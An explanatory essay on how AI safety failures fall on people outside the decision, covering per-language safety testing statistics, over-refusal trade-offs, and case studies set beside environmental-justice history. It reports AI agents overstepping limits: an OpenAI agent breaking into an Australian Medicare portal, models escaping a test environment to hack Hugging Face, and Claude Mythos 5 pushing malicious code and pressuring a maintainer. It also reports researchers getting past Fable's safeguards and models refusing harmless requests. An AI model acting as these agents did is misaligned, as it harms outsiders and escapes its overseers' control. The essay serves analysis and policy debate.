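PolyGuard flagged more harmless messages in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. Arabic speakers would have more of their own messages blocked and see more abuse get through. Native speakers judged the cases correctly about 86% of the time, so it was possible to tell them apart.

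Both systems flagged the fewest harmless messages in Hindi, but they also missed much of the hate in that language. A report therefore needs to cover both kinds of error, because false alarms alone would make Hindi speakers look the best treated of all.

Larger systems scored higher on average, but their scores varied more between languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how well each system ranked hateful cases above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average across nine of the languages rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8B version. In Arabic the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. A company that looked only at the average might not notice that the larger version was no better in Hindi.

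All three researchers have ties to a company that sells moderation tools, and two of them founded it. They didn't test the company's products, but they argue for an approach to moderation that it uses. They also tested PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard on moderating hate speech, although both are meant for screening requests to a chatbot.

Filters do little better with chatbot requests in African languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests filters in ten of these languages, including Amharic, Igbo, Wolof and isiZulu, using scenarios from the countries where people speak them. The filters had to label each prompt safe or unsafe. Nearly half of the specialised filters scored 53.1% or less on a measure that combines false alarms and missed harms. About half the prompts were unsafe, so random guessing would score around 50%.

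Azime and colleagues also noticed that chatbots often failed to help with a harmful request only because their answers were too garbled to use. Such an answer does no harm today, but it isn't a working safeguard. In RedVox, the safest speech model misunderstood what people had said in 9.9% of its responses, which explains part of its good result. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small Llama model reproduced song lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. If a developer improves a model's Yoruba without improving its safeguards in Yoruba, its rate of safety failures could rise.

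### A passing average

Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of its requests in language A and 5% in language B. It gives unsafe responses to 0.1% of the requests in A and 4% of those in B. Its average failure rate is:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.295%

If the limit is 0.5%, the chatbot passes comfortably. But its failure rate in language B is 40 times its rate in language A. Out of a million requests, 950,000 are in A and lead to 950 failures, while 50,000 are in B and lead to 2,000. Language B therefore accounts for 5% of the requests and 68% of the failures.

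An average failure rate protects speakers of a language less when fewer requests are in that language. If language A has a failure rate of 0.1% and language B has 5% of the requests, B's failure rate could rise to 8.1% before the average reached a limit of 0.5%. If B had 0.5% of the requests, its failure rate could reach 80%. The customers may also be concentrated in A, which would give the developer little commercial reason to look further once the average is within the limit.

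A limit could apply to the worst-served language instead, or to the ratio between the worst and the best. The next table compares three rules: an average of no more than 0.5%, a rate of no more than 0.5% in every language, and a worst rate no more than twice the best. The first row shows the chatbot above.

| Failure rate in A | Failure rate in B | Failures per million requests | Average rule | Worst-language rule | Ratio rule |
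|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 2,950 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1,150 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5,000 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4% | 4% | 40,000 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The ratio rule does badly on its own. It can fail a chatbot that is fairly safe in both languages while passing one that is equally dangerous in both. A developer could also satisfy it by making the chatbot less safe in language A. The ratio can't be calculated if testers find no failures in the best language. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, for example, Llama gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe responses to 375 prompts in five other languages. A ratio is still useful as a warning that some group is getting a much worse product.

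The worst-language rule protects speakers of B directly, much as HSE's limit for members of the public applies to each person however low the average is. But it lets a chatbot's failure rate in A rise fivefold, as in the third row, which raises total failures from 2,950 to 5,000. A developer could prevent this by adding a stricter limit for the average, say 0.2%, to the 0.5% limit for every language. The chatbot in the second row would pass both, and the one in the third would fail the limit for the average. Whether to accept more total failures to protect the worst-off group is partly an ethical question.

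A practical reason to care most about the least safe language is that attackers can choose which language to use. An average weighted by use describes the typical request from ordinary users, who write in the languages they speak, but not a deliberate attack. A weakness in B can therefore harm people who speak only A, which gives them and the developer's own staff a selfish reason to want it fixed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, recommends covering more languages in tests against attackers than ordinary usage would suggest.

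Any rule for groups also depends on how testers define the groups. A good score for Hindi could come entirely from tests in Devanagari and hide failures in Latin script, just as a good score for English could hide failures in a dialect. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to report results by language, by dialect or script where it matters, and by type of harm, instead of relying on one overall score.

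### The cost of checking

A company can estimate its average failure rate from a fairly small sample because it can pool requests from all languages. If it samples 600 requests in proportion to use, 570 will be in language A and 30 in language B. If the true failure rate in B is 4%, there is a 29% chance that none of those 30 will fail, so the company would learn very little about B from seeing no failures there.

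To test B properly, suppose its true failure rate is r. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, the tester needs enough clean tests that a rate of 0.5% would produce such a result no more than 5% of the time:

0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.5% takes 598 tests without a failure. Showing that it is below 5% takes only 59, while 0.1% takes 2,995. Llama handled 75 English prompts without a failure, which is enough to rule out a rate above roughly 4%, but not a rate of 1% or 2%.

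The 600 tests cover only one type of harm in one language. A model might refuse to help with weapons in Swahili but give dangerous medical advice, and a combined score would hide the difference. Testing ten types of harm in each of ten languages would therefore take 60,000 tests. AfriGuard, which is large for its field, has about 1,000 test prompts per language, of which around 500 are unsafe. If these are spread evenly over its ten categories, each category has about 50, and a perfect score on 50 prompts shows only that the failure rate is below about 6%.

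A good model can also fail this check by bad luck. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 600 tests without a failure. At a true rate of 0.4%, still within the limit, the chance is 9%. Across the 100 combinations of language and harm, the better model would pass in only about 55. A sensible rule would allow a few failures in exchange for more tests. Otherwise a developer might withdraw a useful product from a language where it was already safe enough. Allowing one failure, for example, raises the number of tests needed from about 600 to about 950.

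A language can also come last in a comparison by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages that all had a true error rate of 10%. With 100 test cases per language, the gap between the best and worst results averaged 9.2 percentage points. With 400, it averaged 4.6. They calculate that testers need about 200 cases per language for an 80% chance of detecting one whose true error rate is 10 points higher than the rest, and about 800 if the difference is 5 points.

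The tests must also differ enough from one another. Asking the same 60 questions ten times gives 600 responses but doesn't show how the model would handle a 61st question. Sabadin and colleagues had about 140 cases of veiled hate in each language, but their source had generated them from only about 20 templates. This made the gap between languages expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would have been with 140 independent cases.

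A company that can afford to train a frontier model can easily run 60,000 tests, and Zhang and colleagues collected 32 times as many responses. Writing the tests and grading the responses well is harder. If a native speaker spent two minutes on each response, grading would take 2,000 hours, or five working weeks for one person in each of the ten languages. That is a small expense for a large developer. Covering all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages in the same way would take 1.4 million hours, and for some languages there may be nobody with the right training.

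AI graders cost less than human experts but are less reliable in some languages. The Frontier Model Forum summarises a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute with partners from Japan, Kenya, France and several other countries. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and covered five types of harm. AI graders disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Protection against deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards was consistently the weakest area, especially outside English.

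Translated tests can also miss harms that have no English equivalent. In a separate exercise that Singapore's media regulator organised, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries looked for bias in models' answers in regional languages. They found more than 1,000 stereotypes, including some that an English test would be unlikely to cover. Grading answers about weapons and cyberattacks requires technical expertise as well as fluency, and export controls may restrict who can see the questions.

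Since nobody can test every language fully, the Frontier Model Forum suggests sorting languages into tiers. Languages with many speakers or a high risk of misuse would get full testing, others would get basic testing, and low-resource languages would have a minimum level of safety and some targeted research. This is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, but it could give the least attention to the languages where safeguards are weakest, and the companies would decide each language's tier. A minimum level of safety would also mean little without enough tests to show that a model meets it.

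### Refusing too much

A chatbot that refuses every request in language B has a failure rate of zero in that language and passes the worst-language rule, but it is useless to people who speak B. A limit on unsafe responses therefore needs a matching limit on over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a system refuses, and testers have to measure over-refusal in each language too.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports opposite failures in two models. One refused 94.0% of harmful requests in English but only 74.0% in Turkish. The other refused harmful requests about as reliably in most languages as in English, but its refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the 11 other languages. Those harmless requests were designed to look suspicious, so the rates for everyday questions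 would be lower. A single score that combined both kinds of error could make these models look alike, even though the first would expose Turkish speakers to more danger and the second would deny people answers they had good reason to want.

A very low failure rate may be a sign of over-refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that attacks on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b almost never succeeded, but the model refused a large share of harmless requests in every language tested. The same trade-off can appear within English. Anthropic found that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

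Averages can also hide how often safeguards catch harmless requests from particular groups. When it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said it had set the safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose biologists and security researchers accounted for a tenth of all sessions, and the safeguards triggered in 40% of theirs and 1% of everyone else's. The average would be 4.9%. An average could hide the same problem in a language where a filter often mistakes ordinary speech for abuse.

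Suppose the chatbot's developer cuts the failure rate in B from 4% to 0.4% by making it more cautious there. If 50,000 of a million requests are in B, this prevents 1,800 unsafe responses. If the chatbot also refuses an extra 10% of all requests in B, and those requests are harmless, 5,000 of them go unanswered, or nearly three for every unsafe response prevented. That would be an excellent trade if the unsafe responses were instructions for making a poison, and a poor one if most of them were crude jokes. It would be worse still for people in a town with no doctor or legal clinic, if the chatbot was their only source of help. A developer that knows only its average failure rate across languages can't tell which of these trades it is making for speakers of B.

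## AI harm to people outside the decision

Safety tests measure how often a system fails, but not how its failures affect people. Several documented cases show those effects on people who had no part in the decision to run the system. The same questions apply to each case: who accepted the risk, who was exposed to it, who learned of the danger and when, and who could have stopped it.

### Facebook in Myanmar

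In 2017, Myanmar's security forces killed, tortured and raped members of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes. *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Amnesty International's conclusion that Facebook's algorithms had intensified hatred of the Rohingya in the months and years before the attacks, and that this contributed to the violence.

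Facebook's managers in California accepted the risk when they decided how the algorithms ranked posts and how much to spend on moderation in Burmese. The Rohingya were exposed whether or not they used Facebook, since the danger came from what other people read there. According to Werdmuller, Facebook's teams had received at least fifteen warnings, so the company can't blame a lack of information. Only Facebook could change the ranking, and Myanmar's government was very unlikely to demand a change while its own forces were attacking the Rohingya.

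It is hard to say how much Facebook added to the violence, because the army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before the company existed. Werdmuller thinks that nobody at Facebook wanted a genocide, but that people there didn't care enough about preventing one. The company also bore almost none of the harm, so even managers who cared somewhat had little financial reason to put Myanmar ahead of larger markets.

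### An AI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending for the company. After trying and failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

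| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had documented it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Until the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 in the morning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia found it in a daily check about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The government was therefore responsible for nine of the 92 days. In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie (2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about the other 83 days.

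OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation so that it could give the agencies a detailed account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI now says it should have shared its early findings sooner, and that the model reached four government systems in all. It made sense to wait before sending a full report, but not before sending a warning, because the flaw let an outsider run instructions on the server without a password and a criminal could have used it too. If the chance of that was 0.1% each day, the risk over the 29 days when OpenAI knew about the breach and Services Australia didn't would be about 3%.

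The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of some internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or personal information. Services Australia shares some responsibility, because it had left a security hole in a public website. But OpenAI accepted the risk when it ran an agent without the safeguards its public models usually have. Nobody in Australia could have objected beforehand, because nobody there knew about the agent.

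Australia has a 24-hour cybersecurity operations centre, an AI safety institute and a parliament that can demand documents. In a country with fewer security staff, the email might have gone unread for much longer. The Australian government has since set up a taskforce, and the breach has strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Safety tests that reached outsiders

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old activity after another incident. In July 2026, its models got out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reports that the models were in an internal experiment testing their capabilities. Hugging Face and its users had not agreed to the risk that OpenAI accepted by running the experiment.

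Public bodies can expose outsiders to risk in the same way. In another test that July, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressured its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says no harm resulted.

These tests are harder to judge than the Facebook case, because testing a model for dangerous behaviour can protect everyone, including Hugging Face's users and the maintainer. A test on simulated websites would avoid most of the danger to outsiders, but it might reveal less about how a model behaves on the real internet. Testers who use the real internet for greater realism expose people who haven't agreed to take part.

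*AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Chandran, 2026), an article for the news site Rest of World, reports that OpenAI became the first major AI company to voluntarily pause training over safety concerns, weeks after its models hacked other websites. Anthropic and Meta had reported similar incidents. The pause may have protected other people, but it came too late to protect Hugging Face.

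### Grok's sexualised images

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. They could be harmed without ever using Grok, and many probably found out only when they or someone they knew saw the picture. The users who asked for the images were also to blame, but xAI had decided which images Grok would make.

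Governments responded in different ways and at different speeds:

- On 2 January, India gave X 72 hours to report on what it was doing about the images.
- On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Malaysia blocked it the next day.
- On 12 January, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X.
- Later that week, the Philippines blocked Grok.
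- On 26 January, the European Commission opened its own formal investigation.

On 9 January, X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It also said that it would block users from generating such pictures in places where they were illegal, which meant that people's protection under this measure depended on local law.

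None of the three countries that blocked Grok is home to a leading AI developer, so a country doesn't need one to act quickly. But a block mostly stops people inside the country from using the chatbot. A man in another country could still make an image of a woman in Jakarta, and only xAI and X could protect her from users everywhere. The block also took Grok away from Indonesians who used it for harmless purposes.

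### When nobody is there to catch the mistake

The same failure can do more damage in one setting than another. At Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, a doctor named Jue ran a small experiment with the hospital's interpreters. Without seeing the original English, they translated phrases from Google Translate and large language models back into English. Both ChatGPT and Google Translate had produced nonsense and invented words in Amharic, Somali, and Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

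Harborview's interpreters could catch a mistake like that before it reached a patient, but many clinics have nobody who could. Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) studied medical mistranslations in Tigrinya and Amharic in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*. They point out that human translators are scarce for such languages, which are also the ones that software translates worst. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* gives the example of "waters have broken" being translated as "thrown away water". A midwife who spoke both languages would understand at once, but a nurse who relied on the translation might not realise that a woman was in labour.

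Suppose a translation tool makes a dangerous mistake in 2% of the instructions that patients take home. A hospital's interpreters check every page and catch nine mistakes in ten, so two patients in every 1,000 get dangerous instructions. At a clinic without interpreters, 20 in every 1,000 do. The clinic's patients face ten times the risk from the same tool. Many AI systems make more mistakes in some languages than in others, and if this tool makes more in the clinic's language, the gap will be wider.

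Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, studied eight AI systems in use across seven countries, including India, Kenya and Colombia, and interviewed 17 of the developers and local experts behind them. Two of the systems, both in India, show how much a safeguard depends on the people available to operate it.

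CataractBot answers questions from about 2,000 eye-surgery patients. Doctors check its answers before patients see them, and it passes questions it can't answer to the patient's own doctor. This sometimes takes a while, but patients expect their doctors to be busy. ASHABot helps about 5,000 community health workers. When it had no answer, it sent the question to several local experts, who weren't trained doctors, and combined their replies. The experts had other work and often replied after the health workers had looked elsewhere or, in some cases, left the patient without guidance.

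In both systems, a person was supposed to answer when the AI couldn't. This safeguard often failed in ASHABot because the experts had too little time and because users needed answers immediately, with a patient in front of them. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues conclude that AI can strengthen an institution that already works but can't make up for missing staff.

A shortage of staff and money also affects which dangers a team looks for. All of the projects tried to keep their answers accurate, but none had the time or resources to check for subtler harms such as caste bias. Local experts working on a veterinary chatbot did notice that it gave treatments for goats when farmers asked in Tamil about lambs, because the two words are similar. Without those experts, farmers might have given their lambs the wrong medicine.

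The study warrants some caution because two of its four authors had helped to build CataractBot, ASHABot or a third system, though neither took part in the interviews. The team also interviewed the people who built and ran the systems, not the patients. The study can explain how a safeguard broke down, but it can't show how many people were harmed as a result because the team didn't count injuries.

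Waiting for a safer system can also do harm where services are scarce. One of the eight projects, PROMPTS, answers text messages about pregnancy and childbirth in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, and receives nearly 12,000 questions a day. The AI handles about 80% of them, and a human help desk takes the rest, including medical and urgent ones. Existing models performed too poorly in some African languages, so the team trained its own. One developer estimated that if they had waited a year for commercial models to improve, hundreds of thousands of mothers might have gone without answers.

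### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a US government decision cut off access to an AI model for people around the world. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had also given Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations that were using it to defend against cyberattacks.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter did not detail its security concern. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends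 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, the company suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its other partners in the US and abroad.

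Most Fable users had access to the model for only three days before losing it for 19. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so these users lost the difference between Fable and the next best model. Organisations using Mythos probably lost more, since Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding software flaws. If a flaw went unfixed for two or three more weeks as a result, the people at risk would have included customers of hospitals, banks and power companies who had never heard of Mythos.

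The suspension could also have protected potential victims in every country if attackers had been able to use Fable in a new and dangerous way. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same attack code. Attackers could therefore have switched to another model. Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion, though other researchers could check it by running the same tests on public models. The order was also poorly suited to the danger, because under its terms an American attacker could have kept using Fable.

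The government knew less on 12 June than it did three weeks later, so a short pause to investigate might have been reasonable, though this is hard to judge without the government's reasons. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a transparent process with clear legal rules. Foreign users had even less influence than Anthropic. They couldn't vote for the officials who made the decision, and Anthropic negotiated with those officials on its own behalf.

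The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* concludes that Europe needs alternatives for its cyber defenders because Washington can unilaterally cut off important technology. It adds that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable does, and that US export controls can't reach them. A cutoff order meant to reduce risk could increase it if people abroad switch to models with weaker safeguards.

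Some users were still affected after Fable returned. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints from individual users that the restored model also refused basic biology questions, though these don't measure how often it happened. The article describes the suspension as the first time a government's intervention had led to the loss of general access to a model. That summer, Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

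### How common such harm is

A single case can prove that a kind of harm is possible and show which safeguard failed. The Medicare breach proves that an agent with an ordinary research task can break into a government website, and that the government may not hear about it for months, but it doesn't show how often this happens. OpenAI found the breach in a review that covered billions of test and training runs. If the chance of a break-in were one in a billion per run, ten billion runs would lead to about ten break-ins. The real chance could be higher, since a review may miss some break-ins.

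*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) sorts 1,331 incidents involving children and AI by type of failure. The most common type, found in 779 incidents (59%), was a failure in how people deployed, managed or used a system. For example, the social media company Snap put a chatbot in an app popular with teenagers, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Testing a model by itself would miss many failures like this. The incident counts can't show how likely a child is to be harmed, because nobody knows how many children used these systems safely or how many incidents went unreported.

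Reporting also differs from place to place. Suppose AI systems harm 1,000 people in each of two countries, and journalists and regulators uncover a tenth of the cases in one and a hundredth in the other. A database would list 100 cases in the first country and ten in the second, making the second look ten times safer.

AI systems probably expose people to risks that others accepted for them. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts fewer than 20 published independent audits of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over the past ten years. Researchers have found 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. The paper found no full published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. The United Kingdom, by contrast, had 524 firms selling services to check AI systems in 2024.

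Some audits also stay secret. Eticas, the organisation that published the count, examined a system that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country to predict which are at risk, and found that in practice it mostly detected poverty. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but nobody has released it. Eticas carries out audits and would benefit if funders required them, as it recommends. Still, its count is a good reason not to treat a lack of reported harm in poorer countries as evidence of safety.

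Harm from too much caution is even harder to count. Someone whose photograph Grok altered has the picture as evidence, and Services Australia has records of the breach. But if a mother never got an answer about her pregnancy because a developer waited another year to release a chatbot, she is unlikely to know that it could have helped her, and no incident database will include her.

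## Hazardous waste and the communities that received it

Governments and companies decided who would live beside toxic waste long before AI developers had to decide how much risk to accept. Environmental justice is both a movement against unfair decisions like these and a field of research about them. Researchers ask who ends up near pollution, whether those people had any say, and how much other pollution they already lived with.

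### How Warren County got its landfill

In the summer of 1978, a contractor and his sons sprayed oil containing PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment, from a tanker truck along country roads in North Carolina. A transformer company had hired them to get rid of the oil, and storing it properly was too expensive. They contaminated about 210 miles of roadside in 14 counties. The state dug up the soil and then needed a place to dispose of it.

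Officials looked at 90 sites and narrowed them to two, a section of a public landfill in Chatham County and a farm in Warren County. Residents of Chatham County pressed their county commissioners to withdraw the landfill, and the commissioners did. The farm's owners were facing bankruptcy, so the state could buy their land quickly and cheaply. Warren County's commissioners had already banned PCB disposal there, but the state went ahead, and the governor's administration announced that public sentiment would not stop it. Most of the county's roughly 18,000 residents were Black, and about a fifth were poor.

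The state had some reason to choose Warren County, which had more contaminated roadside than any other county. Officials said that good engineering would make up for unsuitable soil and shallow groundwater. But to save time and money, they had asked for exemptions from the rules requiring a minimum distance from groundwater, an artificial liner and a system for collecting leaks.

When the trucks came in 1982, protesters lay down in front of them, and police made more than 500 arrests in six weeks. The landfill still opened, and by 1993 it held nearly a million gallons of water. According to state data from 1996, about 26,000 gallons a year were flowing out. Contractors finished detoxifying the soil in 2003, at a cost of about $17 million. For two decades, one county had lived with soil whose removal from roadsides benefited people in 14 counties.

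### Counting who lives near the waste

After the protests, a congressional watchdog studied four landfills in the south-eastern United States and found that most people in three of the four surrounding communities were Black. Four sites were too few to show a national pattern, and *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987), by the United Church of Christ Commission for Racial Justice, was the first attempt to look for one. It compared ZIP code areas that had commercial hazardous waste facilities, which take other people's waste for a fee, with areas that had none. The commission had joined the Warren County protests, so it was not neutral, but a research firm helped with the analysis.

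Race predicted the location of these facilities better than any other factor in the study, including income and house prices. This held after the researchers allowed for region and for how urban an area was. They put the odds of getting such a pattern by chance at less than one in 10,000.

The study separately examined closed and abandoned waste sites, with less striking results. Three in five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in communities with such a site, but so did more than half of all Americans.

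ZIP codes are a crude measure, because a facility may sit at the edge of a large one, far from most of its residents and close to people in the next. *Toxic Wastes and Race at Twenty* (Bullard, Mohai and colleagues, 2007), written for the study's twentieth anniversary, instead looked at everyone living within three kilometres of 413 facilities, about 9.2 million people. The table shows the share of residents who were people of colour in each study.

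| Area | 1987 study | 2007 study |
|---|---|---|
| No facility | 12% | 30% |
| One facility (1987) or unclustered facilities (2007) | 24% | 51% |
| Several facilities or a very large landfill (1987), or clustered facilities (2007) | 38% | 69% |

The method had changed and the country had become more diverse by 2007, so that year's higher figures don't prove that the problem had grown. Bullard and colleagues conclude that the older method had understated the gap. Poverty was also higher near the facilities (18%, compared with 12% elsewhere), but race still predicted where facilities were after the researchers accounted for income and education. Neither study measured how many people became ill.

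### Which came first, the people or the waste?

Both studies looked at a single point in time, so they can't show why people and waste are in the same place. In 1994 Vicki Been, a law professor at New York University, pointed out that companies might choose sites fairly and still produce this pattern. A waste facility makes a neighbourhood less pleasant, so people who can afford to leave do. House prices fall, which attracts people with less money. Discrimination by landlords, sellers and lenders also keeps people of colour out of cleaner areas.

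Suppose a facility opens in a neighbourhood where 30% of residents are people of colour, the same as everywhere else. Each year 5% of residents leave, regardless of race, and 70% of those who replace them are people of colour. After 20 years the share is:

0.7 − 0.4 × 0.95²⁰ = 56%

That is also the average Bullard and colleagues found inside their circles. If this were the whole explanation, fairer siting would help only for a while, because even a new facility in a rich white suburb would eventually have poorer neighbours.

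Vicki Been tested her idea that neighbourhoods changed after a facility opened by checking who lived near some well-known sites when they opened. The population around the four south-eastern landfills had been disproportionately Black from the start, which supported the charge of unfair siting. In Houston, she found evidence of both unfair siting and people moving in or out later. In 1997 she and Francis Gupta followed 544 communities across the country. They found that facilities opened between 1970 and 1990 had gone disproportionately to Hispanic areas, but they found no substantial evidence of this for Black areas, and the poorest areas were less likely to get one. They also found little sign that neighbourhoods changed much after a facility opened, which gave little support to Been's explanation.

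Later studies attributed more of the disparity to siting. In Los Angeles County, Pastor, Sadd and Hipp found in 2001 that facilities had gone to minority areas more than minorities had moved towards facilities. Saha and Mohai found a similar pattern in Michigan. Their 2015 national study, which measured distance from facilities rather than relying on official boundaries, found that facilities opened between 1966 and 1995 had gone to places that already had more poor people and people of colour. Those neighbourhoods kept changing afterwards, but mostly continued a trend that had begun a decade or two before the facilities opened. A neighbourhood in transition may have fewer established groups to fight a proposed facility.

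This doesn't rule out some movement towards pollution, since the mix of people in a neighbourhood can change without affecting its population total. But people who move there haven't necessarily accepted the risk freely. Christensen, Sarmiento-Barbieri and Timmins sent enquiries to American landlords under names that suggested different races. In places with little toxic pollution, enquiries under Black or Hispanic names were 41% less likely to get a reply than those under white names. There was no such gap in the most polluted places. A Black or Hispanic family that moved in after the factory opened could therefore have had less choice about where to live than its white neighbours.

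### The World Bank memo

The same questions arise between countries. In December 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed an internal memo suggesting that the bank encourage more dirty industry to move to poor countries. The memo leaked, and *The Economist* published part of it. Summers said the passage was meant to be ironic and to provoke discussion. Lant Pritchett, the economist who drafted it, later said the leaked version left out context that made this clearer. The argument is worth answering whatever they intended, because the method behind it is common.

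The memo gave three reasons. It measured the harm of pollution by the earnings people lose when they fall ill or die, so the harm costs least where wages are lowest. It argued that the first units of pollution do little damage, so clean places can absorb more. Finally, it held that people care more about a clean environment as they get richer, so that a tiny extra risk of prostate cancer, for example, matters less in a country where many children die before age five.

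Two of the three reasons depend on income, but the point about clean places does not. If it is right, it supports moving a factory from Los Angeles to an empty part of Nevada as much as moving it to Africa, and it counts against adding pollution to a poor city that is already heavily polluted.

Economists now usually value safety by what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, not by lost earnings. But the result still depends on income. A common way to adapt a figure from a rich country for a poor one is:

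value in poor country = value in rich country × (poor income ÷ rich income)^ε

Here ε measures how quickly spending on safety rises with income. For the United States, Jones used $10 million per life and an annual output of about $85,000 per person. These figures can be compared with those for a country where annual output is $2,000 per person.

| ε | Value of a life in the poor country | Deaths there that count the same as one American death |
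|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000,000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | $1,530,000 | 6.5 |
| 1 | $235,000 | 42.5 |
| 1.5 | $36,000 | 277 |

Suppose a waste plant would kill ten Americans, a harm valued at $100 million, and moving it abroad would cost $5 million. With ε at 1, the move would pass a cost-benefit test even if the plant killed 400 people there, because their deaths would be valued at only $94 million.

### Is the logic sound?

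The best defence of the memo is that a fair deal could leave everyone better off. Suppose the plant has 100,000 neighbours and exposes each to a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, for ten expected deaths. If the neighbours were American and valued a life at $10 million, each would want about $1,000 to accept the risk. In the poor country, at $235,000 per life, each would want about $24. If the company paid each neighbour there $100, it would spend $10 million instead of the $100 million it would need in America, and each neighbour would get about four times the minimum they would have accepted. Someone who blocks that deal on their behalf may be making the same mistake as a regulator who withholds a useful chatbot.

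A project can pass a cost-benefit test if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Any money paid may go to a landowner or an official instead. In 1988, Nigerians discovered thousands of drums of toxic waste from Italy in the port of Koko, where a local man had agreed to store them for about $100 a month without his neighbours' consent.

The $24 also reflects how little money people have, not how much they want to live. A dollar does more for someone on $2,000 a year than for someone on $85,000. If its value to a person is inversely proportional to income, as in Jones's model when γ is 1, the analyst should count a dollar in the poor country 42.5 times as heavily. This weighting brings the $235,000 back to $10 million and eliminates the supposed saving.

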